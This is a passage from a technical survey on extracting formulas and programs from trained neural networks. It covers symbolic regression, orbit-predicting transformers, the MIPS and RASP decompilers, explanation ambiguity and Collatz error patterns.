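Fitting a formula to a network's outputs does not reveal how the network produces them. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) calls this a fundamental flaw, because the formula may use different input features than the network does.

Wetzel's own method finds the direction in which the network's score rises fastest at each of many inputs, then searches for a formula that rises fastest in the same directions, rather than one that matches the network's outputs. If the directions agree everywhere, each function can be calculated from the other, so both contain the same information. The method suits classifiers because their final outputs are nearly always close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to recover the quantity behind the decision from the outputs alone.

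On six test rules, Wetzel counted four exact forms and two good approximations, compared with three recoveries when a search fitted formulas directly to the labelled data. One of the two "approximations" is better than that. The target rule was

*x*₁*x*₂ / ((*x*₃ − *x*₄)² + (*x*₅ − *x*₆)²) > 1,

and the method returned *x*₁*x*₂ minus the denominator. Because the denominator is positive, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when that difference exceeds 0. With a threshold of 0, which the method leaves the user to find, the two rules classify every input identically. By the standard of exact recovery, this was a success.

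A seventh experiment illustrates Wetzel's objection. The products *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₃*x*₄ were both above 1 in the first class and both below 1 in the second. The network based its decision on their sum, while a formula fitted directly to the labels used only *x*₁*x*₂. Both work on the training data, but they can disagree when one product is above 1 and the other below. If *x*₁*x*₂ is 1.2 and *x*₃*x*₄ is 0.5, the formula puts the input in the first class, but the network puts it in the second because the sum, 1.7, is below the dividing value of 2.

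The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wetzel fitted the simpler formula to the labels rather than the network's answers. A search that included the network's answers on mixed inputs would have found that *x*₁*x*₂ doesn't match them. Investigators are most likely to miss such a mismatch when they sample only inputs like those in the training data.

No training example covered these mixed inputs, just as none covered the ties between two numbers, so even a perfect description of the network would not show which rule the trainer had used. Where the training data do determine the rule, a formula or an extracted automaton can be correct even if the network computes its answers in some other way. The network's mechanism matters when an investigator wants to fit a formula to one part of it, as the standard graph network showed, or to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar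 inputs.

### Recovery rates on current benchmarks

Equation-discovery benchmarks measure how often a search finds a known formula from data that the formula generated. The best-known set, from the work on AI Feynman, contains 100 physics equations. *InsightSR* (August 2026) uses a language model to guide the search and reports exact recovery of 95% of them. *SymbolicLM* (September 2026) trains language models to propose formulas and reports 57.98% on a version of the same benchmark. That figure counts *skeletons*, which are formulas without the values of their constants.

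Software can miss that two formulas are equivalent, so *ERBench* (2026) gives a lower bound based on symbolic checks and an upper bound that also counts formulas that behave correctly without passing those checks.

High scores on famous equations may also reflect memory. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that language models have probably seen these equations in training and could recall them without using the data. A newer benchmark, LLM-SRBench, tries to prevent this by rewriting known equations in unfamiliar forms and adding synthetic ones. On the rewritten equations, *InsightSR* reports a score of 80.18%, up from a previous best of 50.45%. This score measures whether predictions fall within a tolerance, a much looser standard than exact recovery. For an investigator with a trained network, some recall could help by supplying good guesses, as a list of famous hash functions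 did for Alex.

These benchmarks are easier than recovering a rule from a network in one important respect, because their data come from the true formula. When *InsightSR* added noise at a level of only 0.001 to the physics equations, even the looser score was 79%. A network's errors are often larger than that and usually systematic. Lemos and colleagues succeeded with a network whose accelerations were off by several per cent, but they had first narrowed the search to four operations and a few well-chosen variables.

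## Orbit predictors that did not contain Newton's law

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law from a network that had much of the physics built in. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a transformer without that help. It predicted orbits very accurately, but when they trained it further to output forces, the results looked nothing like Newton's law. They compare the transformer to Johannes Kepler, who found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved that way. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to many other kinds of motion.

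### Good positions, bad forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is very small. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, taken either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate, which ranged from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own *token*, a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The transformer learned to predict the next token.

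On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the transformer, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet at each moment. Force depends only on the two masses and the distance, so a model that already used those quantities should have needed few examples. Given 1% of the correct forces for the planets of our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

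They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems to output the strength of the force, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula behind its answers. The correct law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ the star's mass and *r* the distance between them. Five random samples of the transformer's answers led to five different formulas, including

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

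For comparison, a simple model received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each answer on the two most similar training cases. The same search found the correct law from this model's answers in all five samples, so the search itself was good enough.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned transformer and one test set, so a single fixed function produced all the answers. Five unrelated formulas more likely mean that no short formula fitted those answers well. The first formula quoted above doesn't contain the distance. In the simulations no planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and for values of *m*₁ that small the formula is nearly constant.

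The comparison was also uneven, because the simple model received the masses and the transformer had to infer them. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so it can hardly be inferred from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be inferred from the motion. This time the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is still wrong but at least has the force increasing with mass and decreasing with distance.

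### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail a test on force for reasons specific to that quantity, so Vafa and colleagues proposed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It checks whether a model, when it learns something new from a few examples, generalizes according to the system's true *state*, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. A planet's state consists of the masses of the planet and star, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star.

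The probe is easiest to follow when there are only a few states. Suppose a counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and a model has learned to predict sequences of moves (left, right or stay). The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe works as follows:

1. Assign each state an output of 0 or 1 at random.
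2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences labelled with those outputs.
3. Record the copy's outputs for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random assignments, 100 times in all.

The assignments are arbitrary, so there is no correct way to extend them to states missing from the examples. But a model that generalizes by position should give the same output to any two sequences that end at the same position, and should often give different outputs to sequences that end at different positions. Let *φ*(*x*) be the true state after sequence *x*, and *m*(*x*) the fine-tuned model's output. The two scores, averaged over all the random assignments and pairs of sequences, are

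R-IB = P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′) )

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same output to inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different outputs to inputs in different states. Both are necessary, because a model that always outputs 0 has a perfect R-IB without distinguishing any states. Random binary outputs for two different states match half of the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

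They tried the probe on the line of positions, which they call a lattice, and on the board game Othello. The Othello models were trained only on lists of moves, and the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. Every model's top-ranked next move was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and at least 99.2% in Othello. The table gives some of the probe's results. LSTM and Mamba-2 carry a running state, as recurrent networks do.

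| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A lattice of five positions is a small finite automaton, so it makes sense that designs with a running state did better on it. The scores were high for two positions and fell as the number grew.

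For orbits, where states are continuous, the random outputs were linear functions of the state. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

On Othello, a transformer that had never seen the game scored about as well as the trained one on R-IB and better on D-IB. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict which player had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The trained transformer had evidently learned a good deal about the board that the probe did not detect, so the Othello scores should be read with some caution.

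Part of what the models learned was a substitute for the board, namely the set of legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board from the moves, its reconstruction often had some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. The probe result was consistent with this. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards that allowed the same next moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs that allowed different ones.

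The models can't have kept only the current legal moves, though. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, and the models nearly always got the later moves right too. The other information about the board must have been available to them, but it seems to have had less influence on how they learned a new task.

### Three changes to the transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to three design choices. They used a slightly simpler version of the data, with one time interval instead of two.

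One problem was representing coordinates as tokens, one for each of 7,000 bins. A transformer starts training with no indication that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so it has to learn the order of the bins from examples. On a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave from limited data, a transformer with 128 bins formed a better internal map of positions than one with 7,000. The remedy is to use fewer bins, or to let the transformer read and output coordinates as ordinary numbers.

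Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better than ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the transformer has to use its own predictions as inputs to predict a long stretch of an orbit, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training but still trained the transformer to predict the true next position, which taught it to compensate for errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every size of training set. Without noise, tokens could still do better when data were plentiful, as they were in the original experiment.

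These two changes produced accurate orbits but not Newton's law. The remaining choice was how many past positions the transformer could see. Under Newton's law, two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a*Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path towards the star. Here *a* is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position and Δ*t* is the time step. A transformer that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Two positions don't determine the ellipse by geometry alone, because an ellipse with the star at one focus has three unknowns (size, elongation and orientation) and each position supplies only one equation.

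To find out which method a transformer used, Liu and colleagues used *linear probes*. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matches a chosen quantity, such as the force. They reported the best R² from any layer:

| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

For the ellipse, Liu and colleagues probed for the lengths of its two half-axes and for a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. As they increased the number of visible positions from 2 to 100, the match with the force weakened steadily and the match with the ellipse improved.

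The transformer that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. As with the graph networks trained on particles, choosing the model with the lowest error would have given a worse source for the law. The two-position limit reflects some knowledge of the answer, since it comes from the form of Newton's equations. It is a much smaller hint than Lemos and colleagues supplied, but an investigator who didn't know the law and tried several limits would have found that models with longer limits predicted better.

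### Whether the force was there all along

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it might destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that this happened to the orbit transformer. They repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which left the transformer unchanged. They tested both methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

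| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, information about a planet's speed and distance had weakened in the deeper layers, while information about mass had not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which they found every star had the same mass. This explanation can't fully account for the five strange formulas if they came from the data Vafa and colleagues describe, in which stars had between 0.5 and 5 solar masses.

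The objection to fine-tuning is convincing, but the claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is too strong. The best formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe was 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover sine term, and the version they report includes neither mass. In a shorter formula from the same search, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), the force grows with distance. Their results agree quite well with those of Liu and colleagues for 100 visible positions. In both cases the transformer represented the force approximately, which is unsurprising because a planet's position already provides a lot of information about the force on it.

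Training a linear probe requires the correct forces, so it is much easier to use probes to confirm a known law than to discover an unknown one. Probes also can't show that a network uses information correctly, only that the network contains it.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They gave a controller an internal model that stored the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise whenever it predicted the next state. Probes could still read the state perfectly, even as the predictions and the controller's performance got worse.

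Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a related problem in trained agents. TD-MPC2 agents contain a predictor of what will happen next, and other parts that evaluate situations and choose actions. Some agents trained on images did well at swinging up a pole even though their predictions were poor. When they removed the other parts and planned with the predictor alone, performance dropped sharply. An investigator who extracted equations from such an agent's predictor would learn little about why the agent succeeded.

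One response is to influence how a network organises its knowledge during training, as Liu and colleagues did by limiting the positions visible to it. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues for this approach more generally, noting that methods for analysing a finished network do not constrain how it organises its knowledge.

### From the ellipse to the law

The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so their orbits were exact ellipses. Continuing an ellipse at the right speed gives the same next position as applying Newton's law, so accuracy on this data could not favour one method over the other. The methods differ only for other kinds of systems, such as a planet moving between two stars, where Newton's law still works but a single ellipse does not. Liu suggests in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, to make ellipse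 fitting fail.

An ellipse-fitting transformer can still lead a person to the law. An investigator could have it predict many orbits and then reason much as Newton did:

1. Each orbit is an ellipse with the star at one focus. Its equation is *r* = *p*/(1 + *e* cos *θ*), where *θ* is the planet's angle around the star, measured from its closest point, and *p* and *e* describe the size and elongation of the orbit.
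2. The line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so *r*² times the planet's angular speed is a constant, *h*. This means that the acceleration points straight at the star.
3. Differentiating the equation of the ellipse twice with respect to time, with *h* held constant, gives an acceleration of *h*²/(*pr*²). Within one orbit, the pull therefore weakens with the square of the distance.
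4. For all planets of the same star, the cube of the ellipse's longer half-axis divided by the square of the orbital period is the same. It follows that *h*²/*p* is also the same, so one law covers all of them.

Fitting an ellipse to hundreds of predicted positions is useful even for someone who wants only the force, because it averages out much of the error from rounding each position to the nearest of 7,000 bins. That rounding could hide most of gravity's effect if the acceleration were calculated directly from three successive positions. In one week, gravity bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by about 0.0145 of its distance from the Sun, and each bin was 0.0143 of that distance wide.

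*NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) describes a system that applied a similar method to the orbits of 308 asteroids. It found first the equal-areas law, then the inverse-square law. The result also held for 31 asteroids left out of the fitting, with a typical error of 8 parts per million in the predicted coefficients. The system worked from asteroid orbits, so it did not have to correct for a transformer's mistakes.

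An investigator could infer a planet's acceleration from the transformer's orbits, but not the full law of force. The orbits contain almost no information about the planet's own mass, *m*₁, so the investigator would have to learn from another source that the force is proportional to it.

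## Translating trained networks into programs

A faithful translation of the orbit transformer into code would produce a program for continuing ellipses. Translating a network reveals the target rule only if the network implements that rule, at least roughly. Researchers have built automatic translators for small recurrent networks and small transformers, and their results give some idea of how closely a network must follow a rule for translation to reveal it.

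### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe MIPS, a system that writes a Python program from a recurrent network. It works as follows:

1. Train many small networks on a task, and keep the smallest one that gets every test answer right.
2. Simplify its weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts the network to a standard form and then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
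3. Turn the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. If a hidden number only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Tabulate which hidden state and output follow from each hidden state and input, and search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables.
5. Put the formulas inside a Python loop that reads the input one item at a time.

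Automaton extraction also groups hidden states, but it gives each group an arbitrary name. Numbering the groups instead lets one formula cover an unlimited number of states, which a running total requires.

One of the easier tasks to follow is adding two binary numbers. The network reads one digit of each number at a time, starting from the right. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, the output digit and the carry. In the program it wrote, the output is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the old carry and the two digits) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. For 011 + 001, or 3 + 1, the program does this:

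| Digits | Old carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs, written from right to left, are 100, which is binary for 4. The program uses the carrying method that children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues translated it into Dafny, a language for proving that code is correct, and proved that it adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly. This is exact recovery in the strict sense for numbers of that length, although they had to state the target rule before they could write the proof.

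MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including parity, recalling earlier numbers and adding up the last few numbers. It failed on others that look just as simple, such as finding the largest number so far. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. This comparison, from January 2024, is out of date, and GPT-4 Turbo saw only a short sample of inputs and outputs for each task.

Michaud and colleagues identified two main reasons for failure. Some networks did not use whole numbers. A network that had to find the most common digit, for instance, tracked it with a continuous quantity. In other cases, the conversion to whole numbers introduced mistakes. When the task was to subtract one absolute value from another, a few entries in the table were wrong. A person could still see the rule, but the formula search found nothing because it accepted only perfect matches. A search that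 allowed a few exceptions but penalized each one, as a two-part code does, would probably have succeeded.

In the experiments by Michaud and colleagues, rounding removed errors too small to make an answer wrong. Their network for the logical OR of two bits was entirely linear, and no linear function outputs exactly 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four possible pairs. The network's reported loss matches outputs of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. Those round to the right answers, so the network counted as 100% accurate, and the program that MIPS generated from it outputs exact 0s and 1s. The experiments do not show whether rounding can also repair a network that gives wrong answers, because Michaud and colleagues dropped every task on which training fell short of 100% accuracy.

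### Decompiling transformers

MIPS depends on a hidden state that passes from one step to the next, which transformers lack. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead translate transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's parts. The main instructions are:

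- *select*, which scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one
- *aggregate*, which uses those scores to take a weighted average over the positions
- *element-wise operation*, which applies a function at each position separately
- *project*, which turns the result into a score for each possible next symbol.

A transformer rescales its internal numbers in every layer by an amount that depends on the input. The initial translation replaces this with a fixed rescaling. If the replacement doesn't change the outputs, the program computes exactly the same function as the transformer. But the program needs a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A one-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent letter in a string became a program of 56 lines, while a four-layer one became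 a program of 16,201,616 lines.

The next stage prunes the program by replacing variables with constants and keeping the replacements that barely change the answers. To avoid writing out millions of lines, it first tests large groups of them together. Both programs for finding the most frequent letter shrank to three lines.

The method then tries to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple ready-made operations called primitives, such as "look at the previous position" or "look for the same symbol". This worked for about a third of the *select* operations and a fifth of the element-wise ones.

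Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if, on at least 90% of test inputs, it gives the same answer as the transformer at every position that matters for the task. This measures fidelity to the transformer, so a program that corrects one of the transformer's mistakes loses credit on that input.

Their shortest program for nested parentheses comes from a transformer that reads strings in which parentheses balance and never nest more than four deep. At each point it has to list the symbols that could come next. With the variables renamed and some details omitted, the program is:

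1. `shares = aggregate(token)` averages all the symbols so far, which gives each symbol's share of the string.
2. `allowed = element_wise_op(shares)` works out which symbols can come next.
3. `scores = project(allowed)` passes the result on unchanged.
4. `prediction = sigmoid(scores)` turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, which the user reads as yes or no.

The second line contains the rule. An opening parenthesis can come next if the share of opening parentheses minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of the marker that starts every string. A closing parenthesis can come next if there are more opening than closing ones, and the string can end if their numbers are equal. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share is that of a single symbol. After "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for "(" and 1/4 for ")". The difference between the last two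 is 1/4, which is less than 4 × 1/4, so the nesting can go deeper.

No primitive matched the operation in the second line, so the program still contains a small piece of the original network there. The researchers worked out the inequalities from that piece's responses to sample inputs. The automatic method found where the transformer makes the decision, but people had to state the rule.

### Which transformers yielded programs

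Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. They therefore expected to recover programs only from transformers that generalised, meaning those with at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The table shows some of their results.

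| Task | Accuracy, up to 50 symbols | Accuracy, 101 to 150 symbols | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 100% | 98.4% | Yes |
| Sorting numbers | 97.8% | 100% | Yes |
| Counting from one number to another | 100% | 94.8% | Yes |
| Parentheses, up to four deep | 100% | 98.3% | Yes |
| No three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% | No |
| Parity | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 50.0% | 0.0% | No |

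Transformers generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method recovered programs for all eight. It recovered none for the other three (parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols). The remaining 17 tasks were formal languages, including the Tomita grammars. Transformers generalised on 14 of these, and the method recovered programs for nine of those 14 and none of the other three.

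A well-learned rule is not always recoverable. The method failed on five languages even though the transformers trained on them scored 100% at every length tested. One of these languages was Tomita grammar 4, which forbids three 0s in a row and which automaton extraction recovers easily. For another, theory suggests that a closely related version of RASP cannot express the rule. The type of network also matters. The transformers failed on parity, but MIPS recovered it from a recurrent network as a single operation.

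### Whether a program can correct its network

These results suggest that program recovery works best on networks that have already learned the rule and so need the least correction. MIPS started only from perfect networks, and Huang and colleagues recovered programs mainly from nearly perfect ones.

The 90% threshold makes this pattern look stronger than it is. The exact target rule matches a network's outputs only as often as the network is correct. The parity transformer was correct about 75% of the time, averaged over the three ranges of length, so the correct program for parity would have fallen below the threshold.

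But the threshold can't explain every failure. One transformer learned to copy strings in which no symbol repeats. After 1,400 training steps, its accuracy was 99.9% on short inputs and 81.0% on the longest, for an average of about 93%. The exact copying rule would have passed the threshold, but the method recovered no program at that point, though it did recover one once training had finished. The method simplifies what is already inside a transformer, and at 1,400 steps the copying procedure was apparently too entangled with other computations for the method to separate it.

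In a few cases, the recovered program does seem to be more accurate than the transformer it came from. Huang and colleagues do not point this out, but their figures for three tasks suggest it:

| Task | Transformer, up to 50 symbols | Transformer, 51 to 100 | Transformer, 101 to 150 | Program, up to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Parentheses, up to 4 deep | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
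| Parentheses, up to 12 deep | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 100% |

In all three cases, the program matched the transformer on 99% of inputs, which is consistent with the two differing mainly where the transformer was wrong. However, the program scores are rounded to whole percentages, and the gain averages less than one percentage point across all lengths.

When the task is to find the most frequent letter, the program probably corrects the transformer's mistakes because it treats all letters alike. Suppose one letter occurs 11 times and another 10 times. A transformer that gives the second letter 15% more weight picks the wrong one, and replacing its learned weights with equal ones corrects the mistake. Averaging the weights in an M-of-N rule works the same way.

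More of the programs lost accuracy than gained it. The sorting program was right on only 90% of inputs, and one of the two counting programs on 86%. A reader could still work out the sorting rule from its program and write an exact version. At each step, the program favours the smallest of the numbers slightly larger than the last one it wrote, and writes that one next.

Another experiment is closer to the situation of an investigator with an imperfect network. Huang and colleagues took six transformers that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but did badly on the longest ones. When they required a program to match the transformer only on the shorter inputs, three of the six became decompilable. They saw limited value in such programs because they would not explain the transformers' failures on longer inputs. That mismatch could help someone who wants the target rule, since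 a program that fits the shorter inputs might stay correct where the transformer goes wrong, as the automaton for Tomita grammar 3 did. Huang and colleagues did not report whether any of these programs was correct on longer inputs.

A solver for logic problems is another imperfect network that seems to follow an exact method. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies ten conditions, each of the form "this or that". It was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first layer reads the conditions and its second evaluates possible assignments. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so a program that tried them all would never make a mistake. However, the researchers already knew the task, which made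 the exact method much easier to recognise.

### Many explanations for one network

Even when a program matches a network perfectly, other programs may match it too. MIPS produced two programs for adding the last five numbers, one with its simplification step and one without. The simplified program stores the five numbers and adds them. The unsimplified program updates five variables with formulas such as *b* − *c* − *d* − *e* + *x* + 480. Some algebra shows that the two programs always give the same total.

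Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of this ambiguity in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search its possible explanations extensively.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give every answer correctly after the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistently with the neurons' activity. The average was about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

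Working in the other direction, they started with two known algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could be carrying them out:

- "*A* or *B*, but not both *A* and *B*"
- "*A* and not *B*, or *B* and not *A*"

To test a candidate location, they changed the values there and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. 159 locations passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks generally had more explanations, and training on several tasks at once reduced the number. Every network they could interpret had more than one circuit interpretation.

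This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses. It matters less for recovering the target rule, because both algorithms are right on all four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling a network.

The ambiguity matters when an investigator uses a network's mechanism to guess how a rule extends to inputs the network cannot take. For three bits, the first algorithm extends naturally to "at least one, but not all", and the second to "exactly one". These rules give opposite answers for the bits 1, 1 and 0. If both algorithms fit the network equally well, examining its mechanism cannot show which rule the trainer intended.

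Stricter tests may narrow the choice. Palumbo and colleagues require an explanation to match the network at each step as well as in its final answers, and they check what happens when the explanation's steps replace the network's own. They test the steps in sequence as well as separately because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 1% of the time, the final result could be wrong up to 10% of the time. But Méloux and colleagues' two algorithms had also passed a test of intermediate steps.

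Comparing several networks trained on the same task may be more useful. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers to find the most frequent letter, starting from different random weights, and recovered the same program from all ten. For copying a string backwards, they recovered four different programs from nine of ten networks. When networks with different mistakes lead to the same program, it is less likely to reflect the errors of any one network. It could still reflect a bias they share or a fault in their common training data.

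Huang and colleagues decompiled one transformer at the end of training and at an earlier point when it already performed about as well. The earlier program was simpler, and it matched its transformer on 99% of inputs, compared with 91% for the later one. Merrill and Tsilivis, however, had found that extra training made automata easier to extract from recurrent networks. An investigator with saved copies from different points in training should therefore try several of them.

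### Language models as translators

Language models can propose a whole program and test it against the network, without translating the weights. The Python version of the Breakout network is one example. But GPT-6 Astra's work on clinical prediction models showed that skill at describing a network is not enough to separate the intended rule from the network's errors.

A language model could help more by suggesting rules that a trainer might have used, as Alex did with hash functions. A proper test would give it an imperfect network, keep the target rule secret and score its program against that rule instead of the network. Casper's number-pair puzzle has this form, but its labelling function has been public since 2023, so a current model might remember the answer, and a fair test would need a new rule.

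## Inferring the rule from the pattern of mistakes

A network's mistakes can be evidence about the rule, though most of the methods described above treat them as noise to remove. A child who says "goed" has evidently learned the rule for past tenses, whereas "went" may only be a memorised word. Networks trained on arithmetic sometimes make similar mistakes, where the wrong answer comes from a formula closely related to the correct one.

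### Wrong answers to a long Collatz step

The clearest example uses the Collatz sequence, the subject of a famous conjecture in number theory. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to calculate several steps of the sequence at once. Their *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number and works as follows:

1. While the number *n* is odd, replace it with (3*n* + 1)/2. These are the up-steps.
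2. While the number is even, halve it. These are the down-steps.
3. Return the result, which is always odd.

Starting from 7, the sequence is 7, 11, 17, 26, 13. That is three steps up and one down, so the answer is 13. Starting from 13, the sequence is 13, 20, 10, 5, with one step up and two down.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57. They trained each one on about 300 million random examples with starting numbers up to a trillion. Only the base used to write the numbers differed, but accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. Accuracy was generally much lower in odd bases than in even ones.

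Each network was nearly always right on some kinds of number and nearly always wrong on the others. The base-11 network, whose overall accuracy was 37%, was right on more than 96% of numbers whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011, and on less than 1% of all others. During training, accuracy rose in sudden jumps, each time because a network had learned new binary endings. The networks learned these endings in the same order in every base.

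Binary endings matter because they determine how many steps to take. In binary, 7 is 111, and the three final 1s mean three up-steps. Charton and Narayanan proved that the ending also determines the number of down-steps. Once both numbers are fixed, the long step becomes a simple formula:

| Up-steps | Down-steps | Binary ending | Formula | Share of odd numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
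| 1 | 1 | 001 | (3*n* + 1)/4 | 25% | 9 → 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1011 | (9*n* + 5)/8 | 12.5% | 11 → 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 1101 | (3*n* + 1)/8 | 12.5% | 13 → 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 00111 | (27*n* + 19)/16 | 6.25% | 7 → 13 |

The base-3 network had learned only the first row and the base-11 network the first two. Eight of the odd-base networks had learned exactly these four rows, which gave them an accuracy of about 56%.

In over 90% of failures, the network used the same formulas and did the arithmetic correctly, apart from small rounding errors, but took the wrong number of steps. It usually took the largest number it had learned so far. The base-11 network never took more than one down-step, so by this pattern it would turn 13 into 10 instead of 5.

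### From the mistakes to the rule

All the formulas in the table are cases of a single one. With *k* up-steps and *k*′ down-steps, the result is

((3/2)ᵏ(*n* + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′.

Each network had learned this formula for a few fixed pairs of *k* and *k*′. In the true rule, *k* and *k*′ depend on *n*, so replacing the constants with the right functions of *n* gives the exact rule.

Those functions are easy to state because, for any odd *n*, exactly one choice of *k* and *k*′, with at least one down-step, makes the result an odd whole number. If *n* is 7, three up-steps lead to 26, and one halving gives 13. Two up-steps lead to 17, which can't be halved evenly, and four lead to 39.5. The target rule is therefore "choose the numbers of steps that give an odd whole number", and it also works for inputs that every network got wrong.

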